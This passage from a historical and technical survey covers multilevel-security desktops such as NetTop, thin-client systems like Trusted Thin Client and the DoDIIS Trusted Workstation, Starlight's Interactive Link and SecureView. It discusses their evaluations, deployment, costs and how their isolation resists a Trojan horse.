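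Seven of the agency's best security evaluators worked on the prototype for ten weeks, with limited help from VMware's developers. They had full control of one virtual machine and could write any program to try to crash another virtual machine or the host. They crashed their own virtual machine, but the host and the other virtual machines kept running. They found no flaw serious enough to stop the project. VMware (2001) then announced a research agreement with the NSA, which its chief scientist said would make the isolation "certifiable."

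Because the evaluators had tested a computer with no network connection, fifteen network security specialists in an NSA intern program spent twelve weeks in the summer of 2001 attacking a NetTop with two virtual machines, each on a different network. They looked for remote attacks that would work against virtual machines but not against the same setup built from physical machines. Some of them were sure they would find "holes big enough to drive a truck through." The host's SELinux policy was so strict that they asked for a looser one to get a foothold. They suggested improvements and raised some concerns about maintaining NetTop over its lifetime, but they also found no fatal flaw.

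If everyone worked full time, the two studies took 250 person-weeks, or about five years of one person's work. That is a serious effort for a prototype, and many of the interns had wanted to prove the design wrong, so the results are good evidence that NetTop had no easily found security holes in 2001.

The two studies are weaker evidence that NetTop had no hard-to-find flaws. Meushaw and Simard describe attempts to crash machines and break in over a network but do not mention searching for covert channels between the virtual machines. Both studies examined small configurations, while the workstation that later went to Central Command could reach six networks. Neither study tested the Regrade Server or attacks by malicious insiders, whom the designers had never tried to stop. The results also applied only to the versions of VMware and Linux that the teams attacked, and researchers later found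 serious flaws in several hypervisors.

### Central Command

The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which developed and approved the agency's security products, was cautious about NetTop because it offered less assurance than the products the directorate usually endorsed. The directorate planned a simple version that would connect only adjacent levels, such as Top Secret and Secret, and would not let users move data between them. Managers met on September 10, 2001, to decide what to do but could not agree.

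After the attacks of the following day, Central Command led the US military response. An official from the directorate visited soon afterwards and suggested NetTop as a remedy for the command's shortage of space and power. The interns were still working on their study, so managers asked what they thought. They considered NetTop good enough to separate adjacent security levels but would not recommend it without reservation for simultaneous access to Unclassified networks.

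The research group, which did not normally build finished products, had to produce one quickly. It redesigned the screens to look like ordinary Windows and added support for two monitors and for six networks on each workstation. Every virtual machine ran Central Command's standard set of Windows software.

Users liked the result, but the support staff did not. At first the NSA provided no round-the-clock help, which Meushaw and Simard call a serious mistake for a headquarters at war. The tools for auditing workstations centrally and configuring them remotely were also poor. Most of the problems had little to do with the basic design, but they gave NetTop a bad reputation at its first major site.

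In the best-known failure, Windows crashed in one virtual machine, and an experienced operator pressed the reset button, as people did with any frozen PC. This restarted the whole computer and every other virtual machine on it, and created problems that had to be cleaned up. On separate computers, the crash would have interrupted work on only one network. The designers later admitted that they should have expected this and made the button restart only the crashed virtual machine.

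The pressure to finish the evaluation passed with the first rush of the coalition effort. Formal decisions took more than 18 months, even after another study of Central Command's own version. The head of the directorate approved NetTop for classified work, but only for separating Top Secret from Secret. An analyst who also needed an Unclassified network would still have needed another computer.

Intelligence agencies had their own approval process, with criteria that were not written for computers running several operating systems at once. Their officials rarely approved such a product on their own, because a connection that one agency accepted could put the others at risk. The developers had to explain virtual machines to one group after another. Much of the delay therefore came from unfamiliar technology and shared responsibility, and a technically stronger product might have taken just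 as long to approve.

### Licenses and a small market

The inventors wanted companies to sell NetTop widely outside government, so that large sales would bring the price down for everyone. They applied for a patent, and they registered the name as a trademark because they had seen Fortezza forced to give up its original name, Tessera. Talks with Compaq stalled during its merger with Hewlett-Packard (HP), and HP took a license in November 2002, almost two years after the talks began. Trusted Computer Solutions (TCS), a smaller company that specialized in government security products, took another license about two years later.

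HP's NetTop sales grew steadily, but the product did not keep up with changes in its commercial components. In 2004 Wanner noted that HP's version did not yet support version 4 of VMware or use the newer Linux kernel with SELinux built in. *Method for secure access to multiple secure networks* (2005), a rival patent application, described NetTop's host system as neither easy nor cheap to support.

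The NSA was not a major customer for NetTop. In July 2001 it had outsourced part of its information technology to a group led by the contractor CSC, according to NSA's *Press Releases & Statements*. Meushaw and Simard explain that NetTop did not fit the terms on which the contractors had bid. The agency had trouble persuading them to accept it, as it had earlier failed to persuade the computer industry to adopt its designs.

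Approvals had widened by August 2007, when Route Fifty's *NSA develops cross-domain for the masses* reported that both companies' products could give access to Top Secret and lower networks at sites where everyone had a high clearance. Under limited conditions, they could also give access to networks at Secret and below. The approvals did not cover moving data between Secret and lower networks, although officials expected that to change by the end of the year. Each approval applied only to one company's version, used for a specific purpose in a specific place, so one customer's approval did little to open the market to others.

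In 2008 Meushaw and Simard counted several thousand NetTops in daily use across the intelligence agencies. If that meant fewer than 10,000, it was less than half a percent of the 2 million DoD computers that the department had once planned to equip with Fortezza cards. The comparison is rough, because many users of those 2 million computers needed only one network, and the intelligence agencies have computers outside that total. But there were clearly too few NetTops to bring prices down as the inventors had hoped.

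The inventors blame part of this on their partners. Both companies sold mainly to defense and intelligence customers and earned much of their money from services, so they had little reason to cut the product's price. The inventors do not know whether other buyers lacked interest or had never heard of NetTop. They also blame the NSA's culture, which favored high-assurance equipment and large traditional contracts over patents and licenses.

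Lack of interest seems the more likely explanation. VMware grew rapidly over the same period, so companies were willing to buy virtual machines. NetTop added strict separation between networks of different sensitivity, but few businesses had a separate network for each level. The inventors found other uses for the design, including secure wireless links and running old and new versions of Windows side by side, but a business that wanted two versions of Windows could buy VMware without the NSA's special host.

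### Was it secure enough?

Karger disagreed with the NSA's description of NetTop as high assurance. The title of the agency's 2000 article placed it in "High Assurance Applications," but high assurance normally means EAL6 or above. When Karger wrote in 2005, nobody had evaluated SELinux, and ordinary Linux had reached only EAL3. Karger doubted that Linux could ever reach high assurance without major rewriting because it was so complex, and the extra features of SELinux added to that complexity.

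Meushaw and Simard replied that NetTop was meant to have a "high impact." Customers had refused to pay for high-assurance products, and NetTop was much safer than the commercial alternatives they were choosing. By 2008 SELinux had an EAL4+ certificate, like most of the host operating systems in approved cross-domain products. Meushaw and Simard also pointed out that agencies were supposed to use NetTop only where every user was cleared for the most sensitive network connected to it.

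This last point answers only part of the objection. If everyone in the room has a Top Secret clearance, nobody at the keyboard can see anything forbidden. But the Secret network extends beyond the room to people without that clearance. Only the hypervisor and the host prevent a Trojan horse in the Top Secret virtual machine from crossing to the Secret one and sending those people Top Secret files.

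The restriction to adjacent levels is a better defense because it limits the damage from a leak. A leak from Top Secret to Secret reaches a closed network whose users all have clearances, while a leak to an Unclassified network could reach the internet. Karger describes a similar case, a Pentagon computer that held Top Secret information but also served users with only Secret clearances. Under the older guidance, such a system typically needed about EAL5. SELinux was certified one level lower, and its certificate did not cover VMware.

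Karger was therefore right about the label, and the officials who approved NetTop seem to have agreed in practice, because they limited it to uses where a failure would do less harm. The inventors report that it withstood the evaluations and attempts to exploit known weaknesses in VMware. This is encouraging, but they had a stake in the outcome, and the public would probably not hear about a leak between classified networks.

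Karger (2009), in *Securing Virtual Machine Monitors*, later argued more generally that a virtual machine is less safe than a physical server. A system on its own computer is secure if its operating system works correctly, but in a virtual machine it also needs the hypervisor to work correctly, so there is always more code that can fail. In a survey of business technology professionals, 55 percent considered a virtual machine as safe as a physical server, and another 20 percent considered it safer. Karger thought that papers such as the NSA's article on NetTop encouraged this view.

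The argument is sound for the layout with two networks, in which NetTop replaces two unconnected computers. NetTop could approach their level of security but never match it. Whether the original laptop improves security depends on what it replaces. It is weaker than a separate hardware encryptor but stronger than encryption software inside Windows, because an attacker has to break the isolation as well as Windows.

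### Isolation without sharing

Karger also complained that NetTop, as a pure isolation hypervisor, kept the levels apart too completely. Such a hypervisor is easy to build because it enforces only one rule, but Karger expected that users would almost immediately want to transfer data between levels.

Karger preferred a sharing hypervisor, which would keep the virtual machines' disks in a common file store. The shipping schedules would be on a disk labeled Unclassified, which the Secret machine could read but not change, so the analyst would see a colleague's correction at once. Windows would not need to handle security levels, because the hypervisor would control access to the disks.

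The file store would also help with downgrading. It could keep a file frozen during a review that might take hours, then change the label in a single step, so a failure partway through would leave the old label in place.

Karger thought this store could be simpler than an ordinary file system. Most of the files would be virtual disks, which are large and rarely change size, so the store could give each one a fixed block of space. He preferred to build it into the hypervisor, because a store in its own virtual machine would add switches between machines to every read or write. But he warned that theory was a poor guide to hypervisor performance and that designers should measure before deciding.

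The inventors had anticipated the complaint with their Regrade Server. They also built BoxTop, a version for analysts who had to open suspicious files. A one-way connection carried the files into a quarantined virtual machine, a special printing mechanism let information out for reports, and a button restored the quarantined machine to a clean state. BoxTop showed that one-way transfers inside a NetTop were possible, but it was built to protect analysts from dangerous files, which is easier than stopping secrets from leaking to a lower level.

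The deployment record supports Karger's prediction. The directorate's plan for the first product prohibited transfers, and in 2007 the companies were still waiting for permission to offer some of them. Even permitted transfers would have required human work. One practitioner told Route Fifty that the intelligence agencies' rules required two cleared people to review each transfer. The NSA's planned successor was the High Assurance Platform, and Dobry (2009), in *High Assurance Platform (HAP)*, listed secure movement of data between domains as one of the platform's two main capabilities.

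Karger's alternative did no better in the market. Digital Equipment cancelled one of his best examples of a secure sharing hypervisor, a high-security product, in 1990 for lack of customers. NetTop gave users less than they wanted, but thousands had it on their desks. It also made transfers no harder for people who had been using separate computers.

### Were separate computers cheap enough?

Karger's advice for desktops was to buy a computer for each level rather than accept the complexity and lost speed of a hypervisor.

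This is hard to dispute if the only cost is the PC. NetTop still needed a copy of Windows for each level, as well as a more powerful computer, special software and trained support staff. But Central Command's problem in 2001 was a shortage of space and power, which cheaper PCs did not relieve. Ships and mobile headquarters have the same problem.

NetTop did not solve the problem at Central Command either. Waterman (2009), in *CENTCOM's software revolution*, reported that the command still used 14 physically separate networks and that many users had two to five computers at their desks. Users moved files between networks on thumb drives until the military banned the drives after a worm spread on them and infected Central Command's computers. Slaybaugh (2009), in *A Business Case Analysis (BCA) of the One Box*, described desks cluttered with PCs, monitors and cables, in fairly new buildings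 that needed a lot of extra cooling for the equipment.

Both were writing about One Box One Wire, a project to replace those computers with a single machine running a separation kernel. A Central Command manager told Waterman that it could save more than $230 million over a three-year rollout, and Slaybaugh calculated a net saving of $263.1 million in present value. Both figures were projections for a system not yet in use, and much of Slaybaugh's data came from the project's own team. The plan also put all the networks on one wire, so the figures do not show what NetTop would have saved with a separate network card for each level.

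Even if the true savings were only a small fraction of those estimates, the price of a PC was a poor measure of what separate computers cost. Karger's advice suited an office with spare room and users who needed two networks better than it suited a crowded headquarters with 14. But NetTop still needed a full copy of Windows for every level on every desk, so it had moved most of the maintenance work into one box without reducing it. TCS was already testing a way to reduce that work in 2005. Its NetTop2, described in LinuxDevices' *Linux thin-client server OS undergoes EAL4 evaluation, pilot testing* (2005), used a thin client on the desk.

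## Thin clients that display several networks

NetTop put one computer on the desk but left a full copy of Windows there for each level. A thin client moves those copies onto servers. Each network has its own servers, which run the analyst's programs. The device on the desk only displays the programs' output and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. A trusted distribution server sits between the desks and the networks and keeps the levels apart. More people used this design than used NetTop. In May 2006 one such system, the DoDIIS Trusted Workstation, had 10,000 users.

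### Separate servers for each level

Thin clients reduce maintenance because many people can share a server. *Analysis of Terminal Server Architectures for Thin Clients* (Balmer and Irvine, 2000) estimated that one server could support 15 to 45 users. If 900 analysts each needed three security levels, administrators would have to update 2,700 copies of Windows with local virtual machines, but only 60 to 180 with shared servers.

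Balmer and Irvine compared seven ways of adding these commercial servers to a multilevel network. One server for all levels was efficient but unsafe, because a Trojan horse running for a Top Secret user could copy data to where a Secret user could read it. Giving each level its own server did not help if the servers connected directly to the shared network, because nothing trustworthy protected their traffic there.

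One of the secure layouts put each level's servers behind a trusted server that handled all the traffic. Agencies later adopted much the same layout. Balmer and Irvine expected it to be slow because every keystroke and screen update had to pass through the trusted server. They also warned that a site with many compartments might need more servers than it had PCs. They would have preferred to run the servers for all levels as virtual machines on a highly secure hypervisor, but no such hypervisor was available.

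### The path of a keystroke

Trusted Thin Client, a product that TCS developed from NetTop2, shows how the parts work together. The details here come from a 2017 datasheet by Forcepoint, which owned the product at the time. Suppose the analyst has the Unclassified shipping schedules and the Secret report open in two windows and types one letter in the report.

| Where | What happens | What must be trusted |
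|---|---|---|
| Thin client | The window system sends the letter to the Secret session | The client's operating system, to choose the right session |
| Client network | The letter travels in encrypted form | The encryption, and the certificates that identify each machine |
| Distribution server | The letter leaves through the network port for Secret | The server's operating system, to keep the ports apart |
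| Secret server | The word processor adds the letter and redraws the line | Nothing, as far as separating levels is concerned |
| Distribution server | The new image of the line comes in through the Secret port and goes to the client | The server's operating system again |
| Thin client | The line changes in the window labeled Secret | The client's operating system, to label windows correctly and keep sessions from reading each other |

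The Secret server can run ordinary Windows, and even a Trojan horse that fully controls it is directly connected only to the Secret network. The operating systems of the client and the distribution server have to keep the levels separate.

The distribution server and the client both run SELinux, as NetTop's host did. The client uses SELinux's multilevel policy, so the design still uses multilevel security, which it was supposed to avoid. Multilevel security is easier to manage here than on a general-purpose computer because users cannot install programs or keep files on the distribution server. But the server's version of Linux is rated only EAL4+, well below the level set in the older guidance for a true multilevel system, and the rating does not cover the software that Forcepoint added.

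Keystrokes for the Unclassified session carry the greatest risk. The client displays Secret text while sending data to an Unclassified network, so a Trojan horse that took over its operating system could send Secret text disguised as typing. Forcepoint makes the client read-only so that malicious software cannot remain there permanently. Where a system connects to an unclassified network, Forcepoint also removes some features, including remote administration of the distribution server and support for thumb drives and printers plugged into the client.

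### The DoDIIS Trusted Workstation

The DoDIIS Trusted Workstation (DTW) is named after the Department of Defense Intelligence Information System. The DIA directed it, and the Air Force Research Laboratory managed it. According to *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin* (Chen, 2006), analysts were still using ordinary PCs in 2004 to reach as many as 11 networks, depending on their clearances.

The program replaced the PCs with Sun Rays, thin clients made by Sun Microsystems. Oracle's manual, *Sun Ray System Overview*, describes a device with no disk, operating system or applications, only a small piece of built-in software for the keyboard, mouse and display. Each Sun Ray connected to a server running Trusted Solaris, Sun's multilevel operating system, and the server had a physical connection to each network. Because the server drew the whole screen, it also had to label the windows and send each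 keystroke to the right session. Security therefore depended less on the device at the desk and more on the server. Large sites used servers with up to 72 processors.

Network Computing's *Reason To Share* reported in late 2004 that the Pacific, Joint Forces, European, Central and Northern Commands had installed the DTW or were testing it. The laboratory wanted to convert 20 percent of its 25,000 to 30,000 desktops by September 2005 and 80 percent by the end of fiscal 2007, but it fell behind schedule. Chen reported 10,000 users in May 2006 and a plan to add 8,000 by late 2008. That would have brought the total to between 60 and 72 percent a year after the 80 percent deadline.

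The Air Force Research Laboratory's *DoDIIS Trusted Workstation Version 3.2 Installed at Multiple Sites* (2006) lists new installations for the Multinational Force in Baghdad, US Transportation Command, Marine Corps intelligence, the Pentagon's intelligence office and a Pacific Command site in South Korea. But commands that installed the DTW did not always get rid of their separate computers. Central Command, an early user, still had desks crowded with PCs in 2009.

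With fewer machines to look after at each site, the DIA could also centralize its servers. In 2006 it was moving them from about 900 sites to five regional data centers. Ryan Durante, the program manager, gave no total for the savings, but he told Chen that they were "phenomenal" and that many were indirect, such as lower costs for administration, power and cooling.

The Air Force Research Laboratory later had another thin client, SABER, which was probably the DTW's successor. The laboratory's slides, *SecureView Overview* (2013), list SABER among current products and the DTW among past innovations. The changeover was not complete, because the slides list certification efforts for both SABER 4.3.1 and DTW 4.1.1. The laboratory claimed more than 100,000 users for all its products together, and SABER's share is not public.

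### From Trusted Computer Solutions to Everfox

TCS supplied the core software for the DTW, according to FedTech's *Layer by Layer* (2009), and sold NetTop2 as a separate product. Brown reported in *Linux thin client software certified "Secret"* (2008) that NetTop2 had become Trusted Thin Client and that the US Coast Guard had helped it get its government approvals. The first approval, in late 2006, covered networks at Top Secret and below.

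Approval to connect SIPRNet and NIPRNet took longer. The Coast Guard began the process in October 2006 and finished in July 2008. Ed Hammersla, the chief operating officer of TCS, said in GCN's *TCS thin client SABI-certified* (2008) that a link to an unclassified network requires a more rigorous process than a link between classified ones. The NSA had been cautious about NetTop for the same reason.

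Hammersla called the product "access-only," so the analyst would still have had to retype the paragraph about shipping schedules. TCS sold a separate product for transferring whole documents, which sent each one to the required reviewers.

Forcepoint's case study *US Air Force Central Command* describes how the command replaced about 95 percent of the desktops in an air operations center with thin clients, in a rollout of 1,648 seats. In 2008 one distribution server could manage up to 200 clients, so a rollout of that size would have needed at least nine servers, plus spares. Another Forcepoint case study, *Increasing security and reducing costs through the single information environment*, describes a pilot by Australia's Department of Defence with 500 users at 14 sites. The department had roughly 100,000 users, but only 15 percent of them needed its Secret and Restricted networks at the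 same time, so most may have had no use for a multilevel desktop.

Forcepoint's federal business has since become a separate company, Everfox. Everfox (2024) announced a new version of Trusted Thin Client that was on the NSA's list of approved cross-domain products. Smith reports in *Everfox MESA Added to NCDSMO Baseline Product List for Cross-Domain Data Sharing* that the list now also includes MESA, an Everfox platform that uses the thin client to connect people in different organizations.

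On February 23, 2026, Everfox announced that Microsoft had approved Trusted Thin Client for all its Azure clouds, including the separate ones for Secret and Top Secret work. An agency can therefore rent the servers behind each window instead of running them itself. The levels still need separate clouds, so this mainly changes who maintains the duplicate servers. Microsoft's approval is weaker evidence of security than the NSA's listing because Microsoft is a business partner of Everfox.

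Reliable user numbers for the current product are scarce. Everfox's product page, *Trusted Thin Client*, advertises capacity for more than 60 networks and 100,000 users, but this is not a count of actual users. Contract records show continued government demand. Starbridge, a site that collects such records, lists an order to install Trusted Thin Client, effective May 2025. HigherGov (2025), a similar site, lists a one-year FBI order to Everfox worth up to $4.85 million. The listing does not name the product, but it records only one bid, which suggests the FBI had few alternatives or did not want to switch.

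### Starlight

Trusted Thin Client relies on software to keep Secret text out of the keystrokes that go to an Unclassified session. Australian defense scientists had already found a way to do this with hardware. Mark Anderson was the main inventor of their system, Starlight, in 1992. *Starlight* (Anderson, North and colleagues, 1996) presented the system's Interactive Link as an add-on for ordinary PCs on classified networks.

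The link has two trusted parts, a keyboard switch and a data diode, which is a one-way fiber-optic link like those that carry files between networks. The analyst's PC belongs to the Secret network. To use the Unclassified network, the analyst presses a button on the switch, and typing and screen images then take different routes:

keyboard → switch → Unclassified server

Unclassified server → diode → Secret server → window on the Secret PC

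The keystrokes never enter the Secret PC. A Trojan horse on that PC could read or alter the picture of the Unclassified session, but it could not send anything back through the link. Tenix Datagate's *Interactive Link Data Diode Device Common Criteria Security Target* (2005) describes a diode with no software, designed to keep data from flowing backward even if a component fails.

A Trojan horse could still draw a fake Secret window on the screen and trick the analyst into typing a secret while the switch is set to Unclassified. The only reliable warning comes from the large lights on the switch that show the network in use.

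GCN's *Network security's one-way data street* (2005) describes a hands-on test of the system. The Unclassified session had a noticeable but tolerable lag. The testers could copy text and images up to the Secret network through the diode, although Trusted Thin Client did not allow such copying. A filter blocked program files even after the testers had renamed them. Their one security concern was that a keyboard stores a few characters before sending them, so the last letters of a Secret sentence might spill into the Unclassified session when the user pressed the switch. They tried to make this happen but failed.

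The diode cost $30,000 and each user's switch cost $500. Not counting the servers on either side, the hardware cost $3,500 per person if ten people shared a diode and $800 if 100 did. The switch had only two buttons, so it suited someone who needed one lower network much better than an analyst with 11.

*Starlight*, a history by DST Group, the Australian government's defense research agency, credits the Interactive Link with the first EAL7 certificate for any security device, but that rating belongs to the diode. According to GCN, the keyboard switch had EAL5+, and the US *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link* describes an evaluation of the complete link at about EAL5, with additional analysis by the NSA. That evaluation is still stronger evidence than the EAL4+ rating behind Trusted Thin Client, and Starlight has much less to evaluate because it enforces a simpler rule.

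By October 2002, more than 4,500 Starlight devices were in daily use. Australia's defense and foreign affairs departments used them, as did customers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand. BAE Systems now sells the technology, and its *ILink* describes a product range that includes the data diode and software for sending common kinds of data through it.

### Sessions on a server or on the desk

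A stolen thin client contains little or no data, while a NetTop workstation holds a virtual disk for each level and depends on encryption to protect them. But an attacker who breaks into a thin-client system's distribution server may reach the sessions of 200 people, compared with one analyst's sessions on a NetTop host.

Thin clients also depend completely on the network. If it fails, the analyst loses access to every level at once, while someone with local virtual machines can keep working on stored files. If a Sun Ray server fails, its users can log in to a backup server, but they lose their open sessions. However, thin clients let an analyst leave one desk, log in at another and find the same windows open, which local virtual machines do not normally allow.

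A screen of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes about 46 megabits to send in full. The 100-megabit connections that Oracle recommended for Sun Rays could carry about two such screens a second, far too few for smooth motion. To reduce the data, servers send only the parts of the screen that change, usually compressed. That works well for typing, which changes a few hundred pixels at a time, but dragging a satellite image across the screen changes nearly every pixel. Durante said that intelligence analysts work with images a lot.

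Assured Information Security's *SecureView* (2015) promotes local virtual machines on the grounds that their speed does not depend on the network or on how many other people are using a server. The company developed SecureView and had an interest in making this claim, but the arithmetic supports it.

Costs are harder to compare. In 2009, FedTech put a thin client at $199 to $299 and a replacement PC at $500 to $600, and noted that thin clients last longer. One thin client could therefore replace an analyst's three PCs, which would cost $1,500 to $1,800. But the agency would also have to buy enough server capacity for that analyst's three sessions, along with the distribution servers and spares. FedTech estimated $500,000 for a typical system with 1,500 users, or about $333 per user, but didn't list what this included. It also found that agencies hesitated over the initial cost and the need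 for administrators who knew Linux or Unix as well as Windows.

Later estimates mostly come from companies with a financial interest in the products. Everfox promotes a study by the research firm Forrester in which one military intelligence unit earned a 268 percent return over five years from three Everfox products, including the thin client. Intel, which makes the processors that SecureView needs, estimated that SecureView would cost 45 percent less than thin clients. Both results can be right because Intel compared SecureView with thin clients, while Forrester looked at what one customer saved by buying from Everfox.

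An agency can use different methods for different levels. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101* explains that SecureView can run local and thin sessions at the same time. An analyst could study satellite images in a local virtual machine and read email from another network in a thin session that stores no data on the workstation.

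## SecureView: a hypervisor workstation in wide government use

SecureView is a workstation that runs a separate virtual machine for each network. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it in 2010 for the US intelligence agencies, and by August 2022 more than 16,000 people across the federal government were using it. Like NetTop, it keeps each virtual machine at a single security level. But its hypervisor is bare-metal, meaning it runs directly on the hardware, and it relies on security features that Intel has since built into business PCs. Many of its ideas first appeared in the plans for an NSA program meant to replace NetTop.

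### The High Assurance Platform

That program was the High Assurance Platform (HAP). Donald Simard, one of NetTop's inventors, described it in Washington Technology's *Secret sharers gain security, time* (2008) as NetTop on a modern platform. General Dynamics, a defense contractor, won a $17.3 million contract in 2006 to lead the work, and IBM won $9.4 million in late 2007 to help with a second version. VMware (2007) announced that it would supply the hypervisor, as it had for NetTop, and that Special Operations Command would test an early release. According to *Its No Secret* (Ferguson, 2007), each workstation could run up to six virtual machines.

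NSA's *High Assurance Platform Program* describes HAP as a framework with working examples that companies could adapt and sell. The NSA did not plan to sell it itself. In July 2008 General Dynamics announced the first workstation based on HAP, the Trusted Virtual Environment (TVE), which customers could order on a standard Dell desktop. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TVE Trusted Multilevel Computing Solution* lists approvals for connecting classified networks to one another and for connecting Secret networks to Unclassified ones.

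HAP's main advance over NetTop was a check on the workstation's own software. NSA's *Using Trusted Computing Technologies to Provide Security in a Connected World* describes a scheme, called remote attestation, in which a security chip in the PC records which software starts. The PC then sends proof of that record to a server, which decides whether to let the machine onto the network. NetTop's disk encryption made it hard to tamper with the host, but the network could not detect successful tampering.

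HAP did less to improve the separation between virtual machines. The second release, due in fall 2010, still ran VMware's hosted hypervisor on Linux and offered only adjacent pairs of levels, Unclassified with Secret or Secret with Top Secret. In August 2009, Dobry's list of challenges for a third release included adopting a bare-metal hypervisor, breaking up the host operating system, and adding servers that would move data between levels in both directions. SecureView provided the bare-metal hypervisor and broke up much of the host operating system, but it did not provide the two-way data transfer.

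### The intelligence director's request

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked the Air Force Research Laboratory for a secure workstation that could reach several networks. Route Fifty's 2013 hands-on review, *Groundbreaking SecureView empowers intell analysts, protects data*, cites John Woodruff, a program manager at the laboratory, as saying that it was not unusual for an analyst to have six to eight computers, each on a different network.

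A 2013 briefing from the Air Force Research Laboratory lists the conditions SecureView had to meet. It had to be delivered in less than ten months, and there was to be "zero tolerance" for data exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data from a network. The workstation also had to run demanding applications, place little burden on the agency that installed it, and be ready for a new user within four hours. No test can prove that data will never escape, so the zero-tolerance condition mainly guided the choice of design.

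The laboratory analyzed more than a dozen products over six months and chose XenClient, a desktop product from the software company Citrix that used the open-source hypervisor Xen. Hundreds of programmers worked on Xen, and by the laboratory's figures it ran more than 85 percent of the public cloud. Citrix and the laboratory strengthened XenClient to make XenClient XT, which Citrix sold commercially. SecureView was the government's configuration of XenClient XT, with some added components. The NSA's HAP office advised on the design, and another part of the NSA tested it.

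The public dates do not show whether the laboratory met its deadline. It began working with Intel and Citrix in early 2010. Citrix first released XenClient XT in May 2011, according to OpenXT, the open-source project that grew out of it. SecureView received its first approval to operate that August, though a working version may have existed earlier. NetTop, by comparison, had waited more than three and a half years for its first approval. Virtual machines were familiar by 2011, and it probably helped that the request had come from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

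### Measured launch

An intruder with an hour's access to an analyst's workstation might replace its hypervisor with a modified version of Xen that copies Secret text to the Unclassified virtual machine. SecureView therefore measures its own software every time it starts, before it unlocks any user virtual machines.

The first code to run is the firmware installed by the PC's maker. Trmm's *SecureView*, a page of independent technical notes, explains that auditing this firmware is practical because SecureView supports only a few PC models. The laboratory listed twelve supported models in 2013.

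An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology then starts the hypervisor in a controlled way and measures it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a program's code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. The PC keeps its measurements in the registers of a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only ask the chip to combine a new measurement with whatever the register already holds:

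new register value = hash(old register value, measurement of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they started. A modified hypervisor produces a different value, and nothing that runs afterwards can restore the right one.

OpenXT's *Measured Launch, SRTM and DRTM* lists the measured components, which include Xen and its settings, the security policy that Xen enforces, the Linux kernel of the virtual machine that manages the others, and the complete file systems of that machine and of the one that runs the network card. Both file systems are read-only because even a harmless change to a file would alter the measurement.

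The TPM also controls the encryption key for the part of the disk that stores the workstation's configuration. OpenXT's *TPM 2.0* explains that when the installed system starts for the first time, the chip seals this key to the values in nine of its registers. After that, it releases the key only when the registers hold those values again. If somebody has changed Xen, the chip does not release the key, the configuration stays encrypted, and the analyst's virtual machines do not start. An attacker cannot avoid this by deleting the check from the software, because the chip would still hold the key.

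A matching measurement shows only that the software is the same as when the chip sealed the key. The check does not detect a flaw that Xen already had then, or an attacker who breaks into Xen while it is running without changing the disk. Legitimate updates also change the measurements, which would lock the user out. In 2017 OpenXT added a way to calculate the new values in advance, so that a workstation can update itself unattended.

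Some firmware also keeps running after the launch. In a PC's system management mode, this firmware can interrupt the hypervisor and read its memory. The laboratory worked with Intel on the specification for a monitor to confine this firmware, and Dell and HP gave the laboratory access to their code. Trmm's notes describe a later version that the NSA developed itself.

The toolkit lacked one feature of HAP, attestation. A workstation built from the toolkit alone could refuse to start its virtual machines, but it could not prove its condition to a server on the network. OpenXT's documentation, which covers versions up to 2018, lists attestation as future work.

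### Xen and its service machines

Xen starts a control machine called domain 0, which creates and manages the other virtual machines. In an ordinary Xen system, domain 0 runs a full copy of Linux and also manages the disks and network cards, so an attacker who breaks into it controls the whole computer. XenClient XT moved some of these jobs into service machines, small virtual machines that each have one task.

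The network driver machine runs the network card and the software that handles incoming packets. The machine is a likely target because anyone who can send packets to the PC can attack it. The card is also a danger because network cards can write directly into a computer's memory. An Intel feature called VT-d limits the card to the network driver machine's memory, so an outsider who takes over that machine cannot use the card to overwrite Xen.

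Other service machines run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic so it can cross a shared network. A VPN machine sits between the analyst's machine and the network driver machine, neither of which has access to the encryption keys, according to Trmm.

SELinux, which also protected NetTop's host, restricts domain 0 and the service machines. Xen Security Modules, another NSA development, apply similar rules inside the hypervisor. Domain 0 still runs Linux, which is a lot of code to trust. Trmm describes an NSA project to replace domain 0's kernel with a much smaller one that gives each virtual machine a fixed share of the computer's resources.

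The guest machines, which the analyst uses, start last. They run Windows, Linux or Solaris. In 2013, they typically had 2 to 3 gigabytes of memory for each network. A guest can be a complete local machine or a thin one that displays a session from a server. Thin guests share a read-only image and save nothing, so administrators have less to store and update. Complete guests involve the same duplication as NetTop, although a management server lets administrators install and update the copies of Windows remotely.

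SecureView can show windows from several guests on one screen by copying their pixels. Sharing a screen makes it easier to type a secret into the wrong window, so some keyboards change color to match the security level of the active window. The lights on Starlight's keyboard switch served the same purpose.

### What a hostile guest still has to defeat

SecureView's designers assumed that attackers would take over guest machines and tried to limit what they could do next. For example, an attacker who has planted a Trojan horse in the analyst's Secret guest might try to send the report on the port out through the Unclassified network.

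The Trojan horse cannot send data from the Secret guest to the Unclassified one, because the two are not connected. The clipboard doesn't help either, because SecureView has no shared desktop. Route Fifty's reviewer had thought it might be possible to copy data to the PC's desktop and from there to another network. Because the guests are separated this way, the analyst also needs a separate transfer product to copy the paragraph about shipping schedules.

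The most direct attack is on Xen. The processor's virtualization features confine the guest to its own memory, so the Trojan horse would have to exploit a flaw in Xen or the processor to escape. A serious enough flaw in Xen would let it control the entire workstation, because Xen enforces all the other restrictions.

The Trojan horse could instead attack domain 0 or a service machine, which exchange data with the guest to provide its disk, screen and network. It would have to exploit a flaw in that exchange, get around the SELinux policy on the machine it had entered, and then reach the Unclassified network from there. XenClient XT narrowed the connections between these components to leave attackers less to attack. Restarting the workstation also helps. The network driver machine and domain 0 have read-only, measured file systems, so an attacker's changes either disappear or prevent the guests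 from starting.

How much an attacker gains by taking over the network driver machine depends on the cabling. If the machine serves only the Secret network, the attacker gets access to a network the guest could already reach. If several networks share one unclassified cable, the Secret traffic also leaves over that cable, and only the VPN machines keep it unreadable. A Trojan horse that took over every VPN machine in its path could send the report out in plain text.

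As in NetTop, the Trojan horse can still misuse anything the analyst can reach on the Secret network. Optional software can also deliberately open small paths between guests. The laboratory's briefing describes an email program from another company that shows messages from several levels in one list and transfers only their metadata. The subject line of a Secret message may itself be Secret, so such a list is safe only if the metadata moves from lower levels to higher ones.

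### Several networks on one cable

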